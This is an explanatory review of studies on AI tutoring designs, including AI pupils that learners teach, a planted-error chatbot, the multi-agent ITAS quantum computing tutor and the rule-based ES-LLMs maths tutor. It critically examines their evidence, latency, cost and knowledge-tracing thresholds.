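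Disagreement is another possible reason. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues had an animated tutor and student discuss scientific case studies, years before language models could play these roles. The characters sometimes contradicted each other and sometimes made false statements, and the human learner had to decide who was right. According to KQED's *What do emotions have to do with learning*, people who said the exercise confused them scored higher on a test. Confusion may have made them think, or the people who noticed the contradictions may already have been paying closer attention.

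Confusion probably helps students learn only if they can work through it. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, used similar contradictions between a tutor and a student character and found that people learned when they had a chance to stop and think about the concept. A five-minute chat with three characters, as in Toronto, may not leave much time for that.

It may also matter whose mistakes the classmate makes. *Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) proposes a teacher agent and a companion agent for English composition. The companion repeats errors that the learner has already overcome, so the learner can correct them. The paper tests whether the companion's mistakes resemble the learner's. This resemblance is hard to achieve, since the simulated students described earlier rarely made the same errors as real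 ones.

### Teaching an AI pupil

Some designers go further and have the learner teach the AI. *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (2021) explains that when one person tutors another, the tutor learns more if the pupil struggles, most likely because the tutor has to reflect, explain and rework the problem from several angles. The pupil doesn't get the same benefit, so it helps if the pupil is a program. Students also tend to try harder for a pupil than for themselves, which researchers call the protégé effect.

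Ruffle&Riley (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) is a two-agent system of this kind in which the agents never talk to each other. GPT-4 turns a lesson into a script of questions and lists the facts that a good answer to each should include. Ruffle, the student agent, asks the learner to explain the answer to each question and follows up until the conversation has covered all the listed facts. Riley, the professor agent, helps on request and asks the learner to revise incorrect statements.

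Schmucker and colleagues tested the system in two online studies with adults, using a short biology lesson. In the first, people who taught Ruffle averaged 5.19 out of 7 on a test afterwards, compared with 5.07 for people who only read the lesson. The second study added a pre-test and questions meant to test deeper understanding. The 34 people who used the agents gained an average of 1.94 points out of 6, and the 38 readers gained 2.16. Neither study found a significant difference in learning, but in the second, the session with the agents took an average of 20.8 minutes, compared with 5.5 for reading.

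Ruffle often accepted incomplete explanations. For example, learners could mention cellular respiration without saying what goes into it or comes out, and the conversation would move on. This undermines the method, which relies on the pupil to make the learner explain. Learners who wrote more gained more, but as on MAIC, this may be because people who understand the material have more to write.

Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, compared an AI pupil with an AI tutor more directly. They had 36 computer science students teach one topic to an AI pupil and then study another with an AI tutor. Students wrote a median of 565 words per conversation when teaching and 284 when being tutored. But the students had already covered the topics in class, and the quiz was easy. The median score was 10 out of 10 after both activities, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.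 Students didn't clearly prefer either role.

### A planted error and a fallible peer

Ruffle's role is to know too little, whereas the AI pupil in a Swiss algorithms course was confidently wrong. Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025), in *LLMs Protégés*, told a small language model to answer O(n), meaning that time grows in proportion to the amount of input, whenever anyone asked how an algorithm's running time grows. That answer is wrong for many algorithms. Comparing every item in a list with every other item, for instance, takes roughly four times as long when the list doubles in length. Students knew that the model had a gap somewhere in the course material, and they could earn bonus points by submitting a conversation that exposed it.

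Students who found a valid error improved by 0.72 grade points more between two exams than students who hadn't taken part, on a scale from 1 to 6. This comparison excludes the bonus points. The researchers calculate that if everyone did the same, the share of students failing the second exam would fall from 28% to 8%.

This projection is based on five people. Of the 75 students in the study, 67 didn't report using the model, three tried and failed, and five succeeded. Those five chose to take part, and they had to know the material well enough to catch the error. The instructor who graded the second exam also knew who had succeeded.

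Kucharavy and colleagues argue that the exercise did more than pick out students who already understood the planted topic, because the five improved across the whole course. They suggest that students revised everything while looking for the gap. But students who were already working harder would show the same improvement. The comments from students who failed to find an error may be more useful than the grades. Some had assumed that the chatbot knew the material better than they did and saw no point in looking for errors.

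*From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger randomised trial with a single AI agent, based on GPT-4o and introduced as a fallible peer. The researchers tested 165 physics undergraduates on common misconceptions about force and motion, and told them that the AI could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. For each question they had missed, students in one group had a three-round discussion with the AI. The control group saw which questions they had missed and explained their reasoning, but then talked with the AI about the history of physics.

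The analysis covered 141 students, and the two groups started at about the same level. On a second test right afterwards, students who had discussed their errors averaged 73.2%, compared with 62.7% for the control group. This is good evidence that the discussions helped, at least in the short term. But no group had the same discussions with an AI presented as an authority, so we can't tell whether an AI peer works better than an AI tutor.

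The AI "peer" was also less fallible than that label implies, because its instructions for the discussions included the correct answers. GPT-4o got about 40% of the questions wrong when it answered them by itself. Physics graduate students who read all 822 discussions still found a definite error in nearly 20% of them, and an inaccurate explanation of the key concept in 11%. Students did about equally well on the matching test question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or inaccurately.

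Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking about and discussing a concept matters more than the quality of the explanation. That is plausible, but the AI's errors didn't occur at random and may have been concentrated in certain questions or kinds of conversation. Since the AI had the correct answer, even a flawed explanation could also point students to the right choice. In 6% of discussions, the graders judged that the student had accepted a wrong explanation and seemed to have learned the concept incorrectly.

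*From Intuition to Understanding* is about students' own mistakes. So is *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a more recent experiment with a single AI tutor that tested discussing a mistake separately from having it explained. Explanations tailored to each learner's error were not detectably better than generic ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing the correct answer. Learning improved when the tutor questioned learners after each error until they reached the answer themselves. These learners spent nearly twice as long practising, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

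## Specialist agents in a university quantum computing course

ITAS (Intelligent Teaching Assistant System) divides the work of tutoring among several agents to make the tutor more reliable. Students see only a single chat window, whereas the Toronto experiment showed its agents on the screen as characters. *ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes the system and its use for a semester in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Students watched recorded lectures, wrote quantum programs in a web notebook, and asked the tutor for help in a chat beside both.

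### The prototype that did too much

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2025) report in *Toward Personalizing Quantum Computing Education* that the first version of the tutor used a single language model to plan the lesson, teach it, decide when the student was ready to move on, and operate the video player and code editor. The model controlled the player and editor through tool calls, which are commands that a model writes for other software to carry out. It made unnecessary calls and left out necessary ones. For example, when a user asked for a video clip, it wrote an explanation instead. It also strayed from the lesson plan and moved to the next step too early or too late.

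The developers blamed overload and split the job between a planning agent and a teaching agent. They report fewer errors after this change. But the two agents had no shared record of the lesson or the student, so the developers added a knowledge graph that both could read and update. The graph is a database of students, videos, lesson steps and the links between them.

The teaching agent still misjudged when to move on. In one test the user wrote "Ok, I think I'm ready to move on", and the agent carried on introducing quantum teleportation. The next redesign gave students four tags: Ready, Hint, Media and Confusion. When a student chose Confusion, the planning agent inserted a short extra lesson. With the tags, the model no longer had to infer what students wanted, but students can also be wrong about whether they are ready.

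The developers tested the prototype only on simulated runs and give no error counts from before and after each change, so the improvements they report rest on their own impression. For the real course they dropped the planning agent, the graph and the tags. Students now advance by passing exercises called checkpoints, and an ordinary database stores their work. This removes the pacing problem, but ITAS no longer adapts the order of lessons to the student.

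### One broken line of code

In the classroom version, every question goes to three specialists at the same time:

| Agent | What it reads besides the question | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The lecture transcript, with timestamps | The relevant segment, its main point, and anything the video leaves out |
| Code | The student's code and its output, plus a list of common errors | The fault, what is already right, the next step, and another approach |
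| Guidance | Teaching instructions for the lesson | The gap in understanding, a way to teach it, and any common misconception |

Early versions of these reports had ten or more fields, which the agents tended to pad, so the developers cut the number of fields to three or four. A fourth agent, the synthesizer, turns the reports into a reply of one to four sentences. It deals with code errors first, then gaps in understanding, then the video, and ends with one thing for the student to do. The orchestrator is fixed code because the order never changes. Unlike the rules in the next section, it doesn't choose a teaching move.

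Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *From Prototype to Classroom*, give an example. A student wants to apply an operation called Pauli-Z to a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in the state |1⟩. Mathematically, the state is the pair of numbers (0, 1), and Z is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying them gives:

Z|1⟩ = (0, −1) = −|1⟩

The student writes * between the operation and the state. In Qiskit, the course's programming library, * multiplies an operation by an ordinary number, so the program stops with the message "other is not a number". The student asks what the message means.

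The video agent finds a relevant part of the lecture but reports that the problem is in the code. The code agent identifies the `*` as the error and notes that the program needs matrix multiplication, for instance with `numpy.dot`. The guidance agent reports that the student has understood the concept. The synthesizer then tells the student that the idea is right, points to the `*`, and suggests the correct syntax without writing the whole program.

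Nearly everything useful in that reply comes from the code agent, and a single model given the code and the error message could probably have helped just as well. The design is more useful when a question spans subjects. For example, one student asked how to use a mathematical property that the lecturer mentions at 30:48, and answering required both the transcript and an explanation of the mathematics.

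When the student submits a checkpoint, a separate agent called the autograder checks both the method and the output and decides whether it passes. Checking the method matters in quantum computing because measuring −|1⟩ gives the same result as measuring |1⟩, so a program that never applied Z could pass a test based only on measurements. The autograder rejected some submissions that had correct results, but the developers don't report how often an instructor would have agreed with its decisions.

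### Dividing by subject or by task

In the prototype, one agent planned and the other taught, but the teaching agent still had to reason about videos, code and concepts. ITAS gives each of these to a different agent. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides argue that this limits the kinds of mistake each agent can make. For example, an agent that sees only the transcript can't confuse it with code.

This argument is sensible for mistakes that mix subjects, but it doesn't cover mistakes within a subject, since the video agent can still choose the wrong segment and the code agent can still misread a line. The synthesizer also handles all three subjects together, so it could mix them up again. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides add that the synthesizer can discard reports with low confidence, but none of the reports has a field for confidence.

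The developers chose three specialists after also trying two and four. With two, one agent had to cover the video along with either code or concepts, and the confusion between subjects returned. With four, including separate agents for syntax errors and program logic, the synthesizer had more to reconcile and the developers saw no fewer failures. They give no counts for these trials either, so although three is a reasonable choice for this course, the trials are weak evidence about how many specialists other tutors should use.

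*Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring with 4D Personalization and Hallucination Detection* (Inoubli, Boussema and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, a 17-agent tutor for financial mathematics. One agent estimates how well the student has mastered each skill, another adjusts the difficulty of questions, and another writes encouragement after three failures in a row. Several of the 17 are formulas or rules rather than language models with roles. The system skips any agent that fails or takes too long, whereas ITAS waits for all three specialists. Running independent agents at the same time cut the system's delay from 5.3 seconds to 3.8.

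In a four-week study, 47 university students averaged 32.1% on a five-question pre-test and 61.0% on later quizzes. But the study had no control group, and the system assigned the later quizzes based on each student's gaps, so the two averages don't come from the same test. Inoubli and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't compared their tutor with a five-agent version, so it's unclear whether the extra agents helped.

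### Waiting for the slowest specialist

Because the specialists work in parallel, their delays don't add up, but the synthesizer can't start until the last one has finished:

total delay ≈ max(video, code, guidance) + synthesizer

The slowest of three is usually slower than any particular one. In the same way, one die averages 3.5, while the highest of three dice averages 4.96. Suppose each specialist is slow 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is:

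1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

So about 14% of replies would be late, not counting delays in the synthesizer. But the agents share Google's servers and probably tend to slow down together, which would bring the figure closer to 5%.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides measured delays by replaying student questions with up to fifty requests in progress at once. They compared three ways of buying access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast Google model that all four agents use. The table gives the median delay in seconds, followed by the delay that 5% of replies exceeded.

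| Simultaneous users | Standard service | Priority service | Reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 / 5.8 | 3.7 / 5.5 | 2.8 / 4.7 |
| 20 | 7.8 / 11.5 | 3.6 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 5.4 |
| 40 | 9.3 / 14.1 | 3.9 / 5.9 | 6.2 / 8.2 |
| 50 | 8.2 / 11.2 | 4.0 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 10.5 |

On the standard service with forty users, one reply in twenty took more than 14 seconds, long enough to discourage some students from asking questions. Reserved capacity was fastest for small groups but slowed once demand exceeded the fixed amount the researchers had bought.

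The video agent was the slowest specialist in just over half of requests on every service, probably because it reads the most text. Even a greeting currently triggers four calls to the model. The developers suggest sending simple questions only to the relevant agents.

The earlier estimate that the team takes 1.9 seconds longer than one agent assumes the single agent would be as fast as one specialist. But a single agent would have to read the transcript, the code and the teaching instructions together, so the real difference may be smaller.

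An average question uses 6,671 input tokens (pieces of words) and 767 output tokens, which together cost less than a cent. At 10,000 questions a semester, the total would be $39 on the standard service or $71 on the priority service. Reserved capacity cost $18,900 a month at the size tested, whether or not anyone used it, so it suits institutions that would use it heavily. These figures cover only the language model, not the work of preparing the transcripts, error lists and grading instructions for the course.

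### Five students and one semester

Five graduate students used ITAS in the pilot. The system logged 10,628 events, of which 7,666 were video actions such as playing, pausing and skipping. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides also report 334 "chat turns", which include messages from both the students and the AI. Students ran code 387 times, 77% of them without an error, and the autograder made 32 checkpoint evaluations.

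The pilot is good evidence that the system could run in a small course. The system worked all semester without a general failure and kept students' work between sessions. Real use also exposed a fault that had not been found in the simulated runs. A software library for drawing circuits was missing, and the share of successful code runs in the third module fell to about 60% until the developers installed it.

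The evidence on reliability is much weaker. The developers reviewed 75 student interactions and found no cases of the tutor confusing one subject with another. But even if the interactions were a random sample and the reviewers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. Most of the questions also gave the agents little chance to confuse code with video. Nine were about implementation and six about the lectures, while the largest group, with 17, asked for advice on how to study.

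Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides found the agents less reliable at two kinds of task within their subjects. Checking states of several qubits requires running code, and making circuits more efficient requires knowledge of the hardware, and specialising an agent does not provide either.

The pilot can't show whether students learned from ITAS. It had no comparison group and no measure of learning, and the instructor designed both the course and the tutor. Participation fell from module to module, although some students returned for the fifth. One student generated more than a thousand video events without running any code, and a tutor that waits for questions can do little for such a student.

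The pilot also can't show that a single agent would have done worse, because the developers didn't try one on the same questions. They acknowledge both limits. The second would be fairly easy to address, since they had already replayed about 100 questions to measure delay. They could give the same questions to one agent with all the lesson material and have experts grade both sets of replies without knowing which system wrote them.

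### Where the 4.4 and 17.2 come from

In place of such a comparison, the developers cite Kim and colleagues' estimates of error amplification, mentioned earlier: 4.4 for coordinated teams and 17.2 for uncoordinated ones. Those experiments varied how the agents communicated. In the uncoordinated teams, agents worked without exchanging messages and a final step combined their answers. In the coordinated teams, an orchestrator handed out parts of the task and reviewed the results. The experiments did not test whether specialists do better than generalists, although Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides describe them as comparing coordinated specialists with independent generalists.

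The two figures are also easy to misread as ratios of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated them from logs of the agents' work, as a measure of how coordination failures build up, with a single agent set at 1. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. The actual failure rates were much closer together:

| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
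|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Coordinated team | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Uncoordinated team | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |

The finding is a reason to coordinate a team if you use one. But a single agent had the lowest amplification and failed about as often as the coordinated team, so the finding doesn't support choosing a team over a single agent.

Kim and colleagues found that teams do best on work they can divide into parallel parts. Searching a transcript and finding a bug can happen in parallel, so the case for using a team is stronger for ITAS than for the fraction tutor described earlier.

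*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why a coordinator might help. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with probability p, independently, and the combined answer is wrong if any error gets through. A coordinator catches a share d of the errors. Then:

chance of failure without a check = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of failure with a check = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With three agents that each err 5% of the time, the first formula gives a 14% chance of failure. If the coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the chance falls to 3.7%. This is a reduction by a factor of about 3.9, which matches the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4. But in this model three agents can at most triple the chance of failure, so they can't produce an amplification of 17.2. This is another sign that the published figures measure something else.

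The benefit in the model depends entirely on d, which nobody has measured for ITAS. The synthesizer's main instructions cover topic order, reply length, the limits of the web notebook and the ban on full solutions. They don't tell it to check the specialists' facts, so an error by the code agent could easily reach the student. A later section covers agents meant to catch such errors.

### What the instructor can see

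ITAS also has an agent for the instructor. An AI tutor collects a detailed record of what students find difficult, but students may ask it things they wouldn't ask a professor, and might stop if the professor read every message. The instructor therefore asks this agent questions, and it reads the record and answers in ordinary language.

The system replaces students' identities with pseudonyms when it first stores their activity. Before the agent replies, fixed code gathers the stored events for one lesson, including the first 300 characters of each chat message, and gives them to the agent with an outline of the lesson. The agent can't search the database or look up who a pseudonym belongs to. This protects identities better than telling a model to keep names secret, since users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. A student could still type identifying details into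 the chat.

When the instructor asked about the second module, the agent reported that several students had stopped watching the lecture at around minute 42. The lecture moved on to multiple qubits at minute 44, but all four checkpoints covered single qubits, so the students had apparently stopped once they had seen what they needed for the exercises. The instructor added exercises on multiple qubits. In another case, two students had failed the checkpoint, and the agent distinguished the one who had used the wrong variable name from the one who had made the * mistake. The developers found these interpretations useful but did not compare them with those of independent experts.

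Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides describe the privacy of this arrangement differently in their two papers on the classroom system. In one, they write that the instructor sees only patterns across the class. In the other, they explain that the agent reads a separate sequence of events for each pseudonym, so an instructor could follow one student's activity through the agent's answers. They designed the system to comply with FERPA, the US law that restricts disclosure of student records, but they acknowledge that full aggregation would protect students better. In a class of five, though, even a summary can reveal a student's identity, since an instructor who learns that one student watches every video and never runs code may well know who it is.

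## Rules that choose the teaching move and a model that words it

ITAS calls its agents in a fixed order, but language models still decide how to help the student. In ES-LLMs (Ensemble of Specialized LLMs), a mathematics tutor from 2026, fixed rules choose the teaching move, such as a hint, feedback or a new problem, and a language model only words it. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* presents the system, designed by Nizam Kadir at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, as a remedy for language models' tendency to give answers away too early.

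### Six bots and one language model

The system has six core agents, each with its own rules:

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| EthicsBot | Blocks harmful content, and hints that the student hasn't yet earned |
| AssessmentBot | Updates the estimate of the student's mastery after each attempt |
| FeedbackBot | Confirms a right answer, or proposes a nudge or a fuller correction |
| ScaffoldBot | Proposes a small, medium or full hint, based on recent errors and a cap on hints |
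| MotivatorBot | Proposes encouragement after a run of errors or when confidence is low |
| TutorBot | Moves to the next problem once estimated mastery passes 0.95 |

Despite the system's name, the agents in ES-LLMs are mostly sets of rules that run in parallel, and a single call to a language model writes the reply. The system is therefore closer to one language model with a rule-based planner than to a team, which makes it a good case for the earlier idea that a planning step outside the conversation could help a tutor give only a hint.

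Several agents can propose a move at once, so the orchestrator ranks them in the order safety, assessment, feedback, scaffolding and motivation. The idea of ranking them comes from robotics, where a layer that avoids collisions can override one that steers towards a goal. Kadir writes in one place that only the top agent acts and in another that the orchestrator passes on an ordered list of decisions. The second description fits the sample dialogues better, since they mix hints with encouragement.

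Suppose the girl with the fraction problem asks for a hint before trying it. ScaffoldBot proposes one, but her attempt count is zero, so EthicsBot cancels it with a "deny hint" action. The tutor tells her to try first. She then answers 2/5. AssessmentBot lowers its estimate of her mastery, FeedbackBot proposes a correction, and ScaffoldBot can now offer a small hint. If she stays stuck, the hints can get more detailed until she reaches the cap, though Kadir doesn't give its value.

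The language model, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the decisions along with the skill, her estimated mastery, her number of attempts and the relevant conversation. It is instructed to combine the decisions into one short reply without changing them. If no model is available, the system uses prewritten sentences.

Using rules to choose the teaching move makes the tutor easier to inspect and adjust. A log records which agents acted on each turn, and a teacher who thinks the tutor withholds hints for too long can have one rule changed. With a single model, the usual remedy is to rewrite the instructions and see what happens. But the rules control only the choice of move, not the wording. A model told to give a small hint about common denominators could still give away the answer by writing that 3/6 and 2/6 make 5/6, and Kadir describes no agent that checks the finished reply for this.

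### Estimating mastery from right and wrong answers

Whether TutorBot moves on depends on its learner model, which applies Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) to each of 102 skills. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) traces the method to Corbett and Anderson in 1994, and *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports that tutoring systems still use it.

BKT assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't. A tutor can't observe this directly, because students who have the skill sometimes slip and students who lack it sometimes guess correctly. The method therefore uses four probabilities:

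- L, that the student has the skill (with a starting value for new students)
- S, that a student who has the skill slips and answers wrongly
- G, that a student who lacks the skill guesses correctly
- T, that a student who lacks the skill learns it after one problem

*BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a simulated programming student, gives the formulas for updating L. The first step takes account of the answer:

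after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = L × S / [L × S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The second step allows for learning from the problem:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the girl starts at L = 0.40, with S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.10, and gets her first problem right. The chance that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The chance that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Her right answer raises the probability that she has the skill to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.775.

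| Right answers in a row | L before | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Her estimate is just below 0.95 after the second right answer and above it after the third. If she got the third problem wrong instead, it would fall to about 0.72 and she would need two more right answers to move on.

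These results depend on the starting values. If she began at 0.43 instead of 0.40, two right answers would be enough, and if she began at 0.10, she would need four. *BEAGLE* also starts at 0.10 but assumes fewer slips and faster learning (S = 0.05, T = 0.25), so she would pass after three. This version of BKT also leaves out forgetting, so her estimate would be the same after a summer without practice. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a probability of forgetting for this reason.

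### What a threshold of 0.95 means

A mastery estimate of 0.95 doesn't mean that the student will answer 95% of problems correctly. With the girl's values, the expected share is:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865

Even if she certainly had the skill, she would answer only 90% of questions correctly because of slips. Kadir suggests that a developer could replace BKT with deep knowledge tracing, a newer method that uses a neural network, without changing the rest of the system. But deep knowledge tracing estimates the chance that the next answer is right. For this girl, an accurate estimate would never reach 0.95, so the system would never move her on from fractions.

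Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, found a large difference in practice as well when they applied the same thresholds to six methods, using records from four education platforms. On records from ASSISTments, a mathematics platform for US schools, students reached a threshold of 0.80 in 88.9% of cases under BKT and 11.3% under deep knowledge tracing.

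BKT was also poor at predicting which answers would be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 51 to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset, when chance would give 50%. Deep knowledge tracing did so 63 to 77% of the time. Raising the BKT threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' accuracy on the next few problems by at most half a percentage point. A more carefully fitted BKT model might do better, but these results give little reason to think that 0.95 marks a real change in what a student can do.

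The uniform rules are fair in the sense Kadir describes, because every student gets the same treatment in the same situation, but the same cutoff can still affect groups differently. Meng and colleagues found that stricter thresholds didn't reliably narrow the gap in later performance between stronger and weaker students. In the most extreme case, students with strong records advanced 3.26 times as often as those with weak ones.

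### Perfect rule-following in 2,400 simulated runs

Kadir compared ES-LLMs with a single GPT-4o-mini model that both chose the teaching move and worded it. For the main test he ran 2,400 simulations with four types of artificial student, from struggling to high-achieving. Each student was a set of BKT probabilities rather than a language model, with the probabilities estimated from ASSISTments records and then varied at random.

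| Average result | ES-LLMs | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the teaching rules | 100% | 62.4% |
| Mastery gain, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Hints per dialogue | 0.44 | 6.8 |
| Reported mastery gain per hint | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Tokens per turn | 590 | 1,300 |
| Response time | 0.63 seconds | 0.80 seconds |

The adherence is perfect because the code cancels every hint before the first attempt, so only a bug could let one through. The simulations are a useful test of the software, but they don't measure whether the rule helps students. The 62.4% figure is more informative because it shows how often a small model departs from such rules when nothing enforces them. However, it's unclear how firmly the single model's instructions told it to wait for an attempt, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

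The single model produced a larger mastery gain than ES-LLMs. Kadir calls this the "Mastery Gain Paradox" and argues that the single model gave too much help, which inflated students' performance while their real mastery stagnated or declined.

This could be right, because the BKT formulas above treat a right answer after a full hint the same as an unaided one. If a tutor told the girl the answers to three problems in a row and she typed each one in, her mastery estimate would still rise from 0.40 to 0.989.

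But Kadir's results don't establish that this happened in the simulations. In a simulation, the researcher can look up whether each student has the skill, which isn't possible in a classroom, or can test the students without hints. Kadir reports neither, so the inflation is his interpretation of the gain. The artificial students learned more from the single model if the 0.70 reflects their actual state, but if it reflects only the tutor's estimate, we don't know which group learned more.

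ES-LLMs may also have given too little help. Its students received less than one hint for every two dialogues, and the standard deviation of their gains (0.42) was larger than the average gain, so some of them must have gained very little. A strict rule against early hints doesn't resolve the assistance dilemma described earlier.

Kadir's other defence of the smaller gain is that ES-LLMs was 3.3 times as efficient with hints. He defines hint efficiency as mastery gain per hint, but the reported averages don't fit together:

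single model: 0.70 / 6.8 ≈ 0.10, as reported

ES-LLMs: 0.40 / 0.44 ≈ 0.91, compared with 0.33 as reported

He may have calculated the ratio for each dialogue and then averaged the ratios. But with an average of 0.44 hints, at least 56% of the ES-LLMs dialogues had no hints, so gain per hint is undefined for them. The result depends on how he handled those dialogues, which the paper doesn't explain. The measure is poor in any case, because it counts everything a student gains as the result of hints, including gains from unaided practice, so a tutor can score well by giving almost no hints.

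The savings in cost and time are easier to accept. ES-LLMs calls a language model once per turn, compared with four times for ITAS, and sends it a short summary instead of the full conversation. Kadir puts the saving over the single model at $1.41 per 1,000 sessions, which is too small to matter much to a school.

### What six experts preferred

The stronger evidence for ES-LLMs comes from people who read its dialogues. Kadir sorted real ASSISTments histories into eight patterns, such as "hint abuse" and "deep struggle", and combined each with three levels of difficulty to make 24 scenarios. Both tutors produced a dialogue for each scenario. Six educators and education researchers then compared each pair without knowing which tutor was which.

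The experts preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of 144 comparisons (91.7%) and the single model in 10, with two ties. The largest difference was in scaffolding and guidance, where ES-LLMs averaged 4.67 out of 5 and the single model 2.68. They liked that ES-LLMs withheld the answer from students who kept typing "idk", and that it switched to a pizza example when a student was stuck. The single model once told a student that an answer was close when it was completely wrong. Some experts preferred the single model on trivial problems such as 1 + 1, where the extra support got in the way.

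This is good evidence that educators prefer rule-guided replies to those of a small model with ordinary instructions. It's weaker evidence for the rules themselves, because Kadir didn't try a single model with worked examples or a step for criticising its own draft, and he acknowledges that such a model might have done better. The 144 comparisons also come from only 24 pairs of dialogues. The experts were judging the behaviour the rules were designed to produce, but they couldn't tell whether a student would learn more from it, and no student took a test.

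### One record for six agents

ES-LLMs keeps nearly all teaching decisions away from the language model. The programming tutor in *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) gives models more to do but controls what they can change. Its six agents assess code, track the learner, give hints, choose problems, schedule reviews and monitor motivation. All six work from one record of the student's estimated mastery, misconceptions, review dates and signs of engagement.

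Only the orchestrator can write to this record. The agents propose changes, and the orchestrator checks them against format and safety rules before saving them together as a new version. David and Ghosh call this a single-writer policy. Without it, two agents could edit the same version of the record at once, and the second to save would erase the first agent's changes. The early ITAS prototype had a related problem because its planning and teaching agents at first shared no record.

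Suppose a student solves a recursion problem correctly but slowly, after several hints. The orchestrator first calls the assessment agent, which runs the code against test cases. The learner profiler then proposes a small rise in mastery, because the update formula subtracts points for each hint and for extra time. The scheduling agent schedules the next review of recursion sooner, and the agent that chooses problems keeps recursion in the student's "growth zone", which covers mastery from 0.3 to 0.7. By default, 50% of problems come from this zone, 40% are due reviews, and 10% are harder challenges.

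The deduction for hints improves on the BKT formulas above by making it harder for a student to reach mastery with answers that relied on hints. IntelliCode also uses fixed code to run the profiler and choose problems, and language models to review code and write hints. The hints have five levels, from asking what the student has tried to pointing at a particular part of the code.

Having a single writer prevents conflicting changes to the record, but a mistaken mastery estimate can still mislead every agent, as in the fraction example. The version history would at least help a developer find when the mistake was entered.

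There is little evidence that the design helps. In a simulation of 14 days of study, ten artificial learners gained an average of 3.4 points of estimated mastery on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.5 points for a version with random problems, one attempt at each and no hints. The two versions differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the agents or the shared record contributed.

### How simulated students and model judges mislead

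BKT probabilities determine how Kadir's artificial students behave, and the tutor also uses BKT to estimate what they know, so the learner model fits them far better than it would fit a child. Meng and colleagues' results show how loosely such a model can fit real students. Kadir acknowledges that idealised learners don't capture unpredictable slips or wandering attention, and describes the simulations as a first step before classroom studies.

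Language models that play students have a different weakness: they are too capable. When Scarlatos and colleagues asked models to continue real tutoring chats, the models overestimated how often students answer correctly. They also wrote in a way that few children do. Real students averaged 4.1 words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 even with a real chat as an example. Where one student typed "yes", another model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Even with a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation, GPT-4.1 reproduced the student's error in only 19% of cases. Two participants in *TutorUp* (2025), which used simulated students to train human tutors, also found them "too smart".

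A simulated student that is too capable makes a weak tutor look good, because it can solve the problem after a vague hint that would leave a real student still confused. Adak and colleagues list related faults. A simulated student may express confusion without an underlying gap in knowledge and then recover unrealistically fast, or it may have access to the answer it is supposed to find. If the same family of models plays the student and judges the tutor, the tutor can also suit that family's habits instead of students' needs. This is riskier when developers train a tutor on such simulations, because training will reinforce whatever the simulated student responds to.

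Model judges have their own biases. Kadir had six models from different developers compare the same 24 pairs of dialogues that the experts had read, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own family. The models also preferred ES-LLMs, but in 79.2% of comparisons, compared with 91.7% for the experts. They gave both tutors higher average ratings than the experts did on all seven aspects of teaching. Their average rating for ES-LLMs' tone was 5.00 out of 5, so it could not have shown any further improvement.

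In this case, the model judges' overall preference matched the experts'. That makes the model judges useful for catching obvious failures cheaply, one of the uses Kadir suggests, but not for measuring learning.

### Nine studies out of 88

Adak and colleagues' audit of 88 studies shows how rarely researchers follow the whole path from estimating what a student knows to measuring what happens next. They looked for four elements:

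| Element | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| A measured outcome for the learner or task | 34 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
| A teaching action that depends on that estimate | 14 |
| All four together | 9 |

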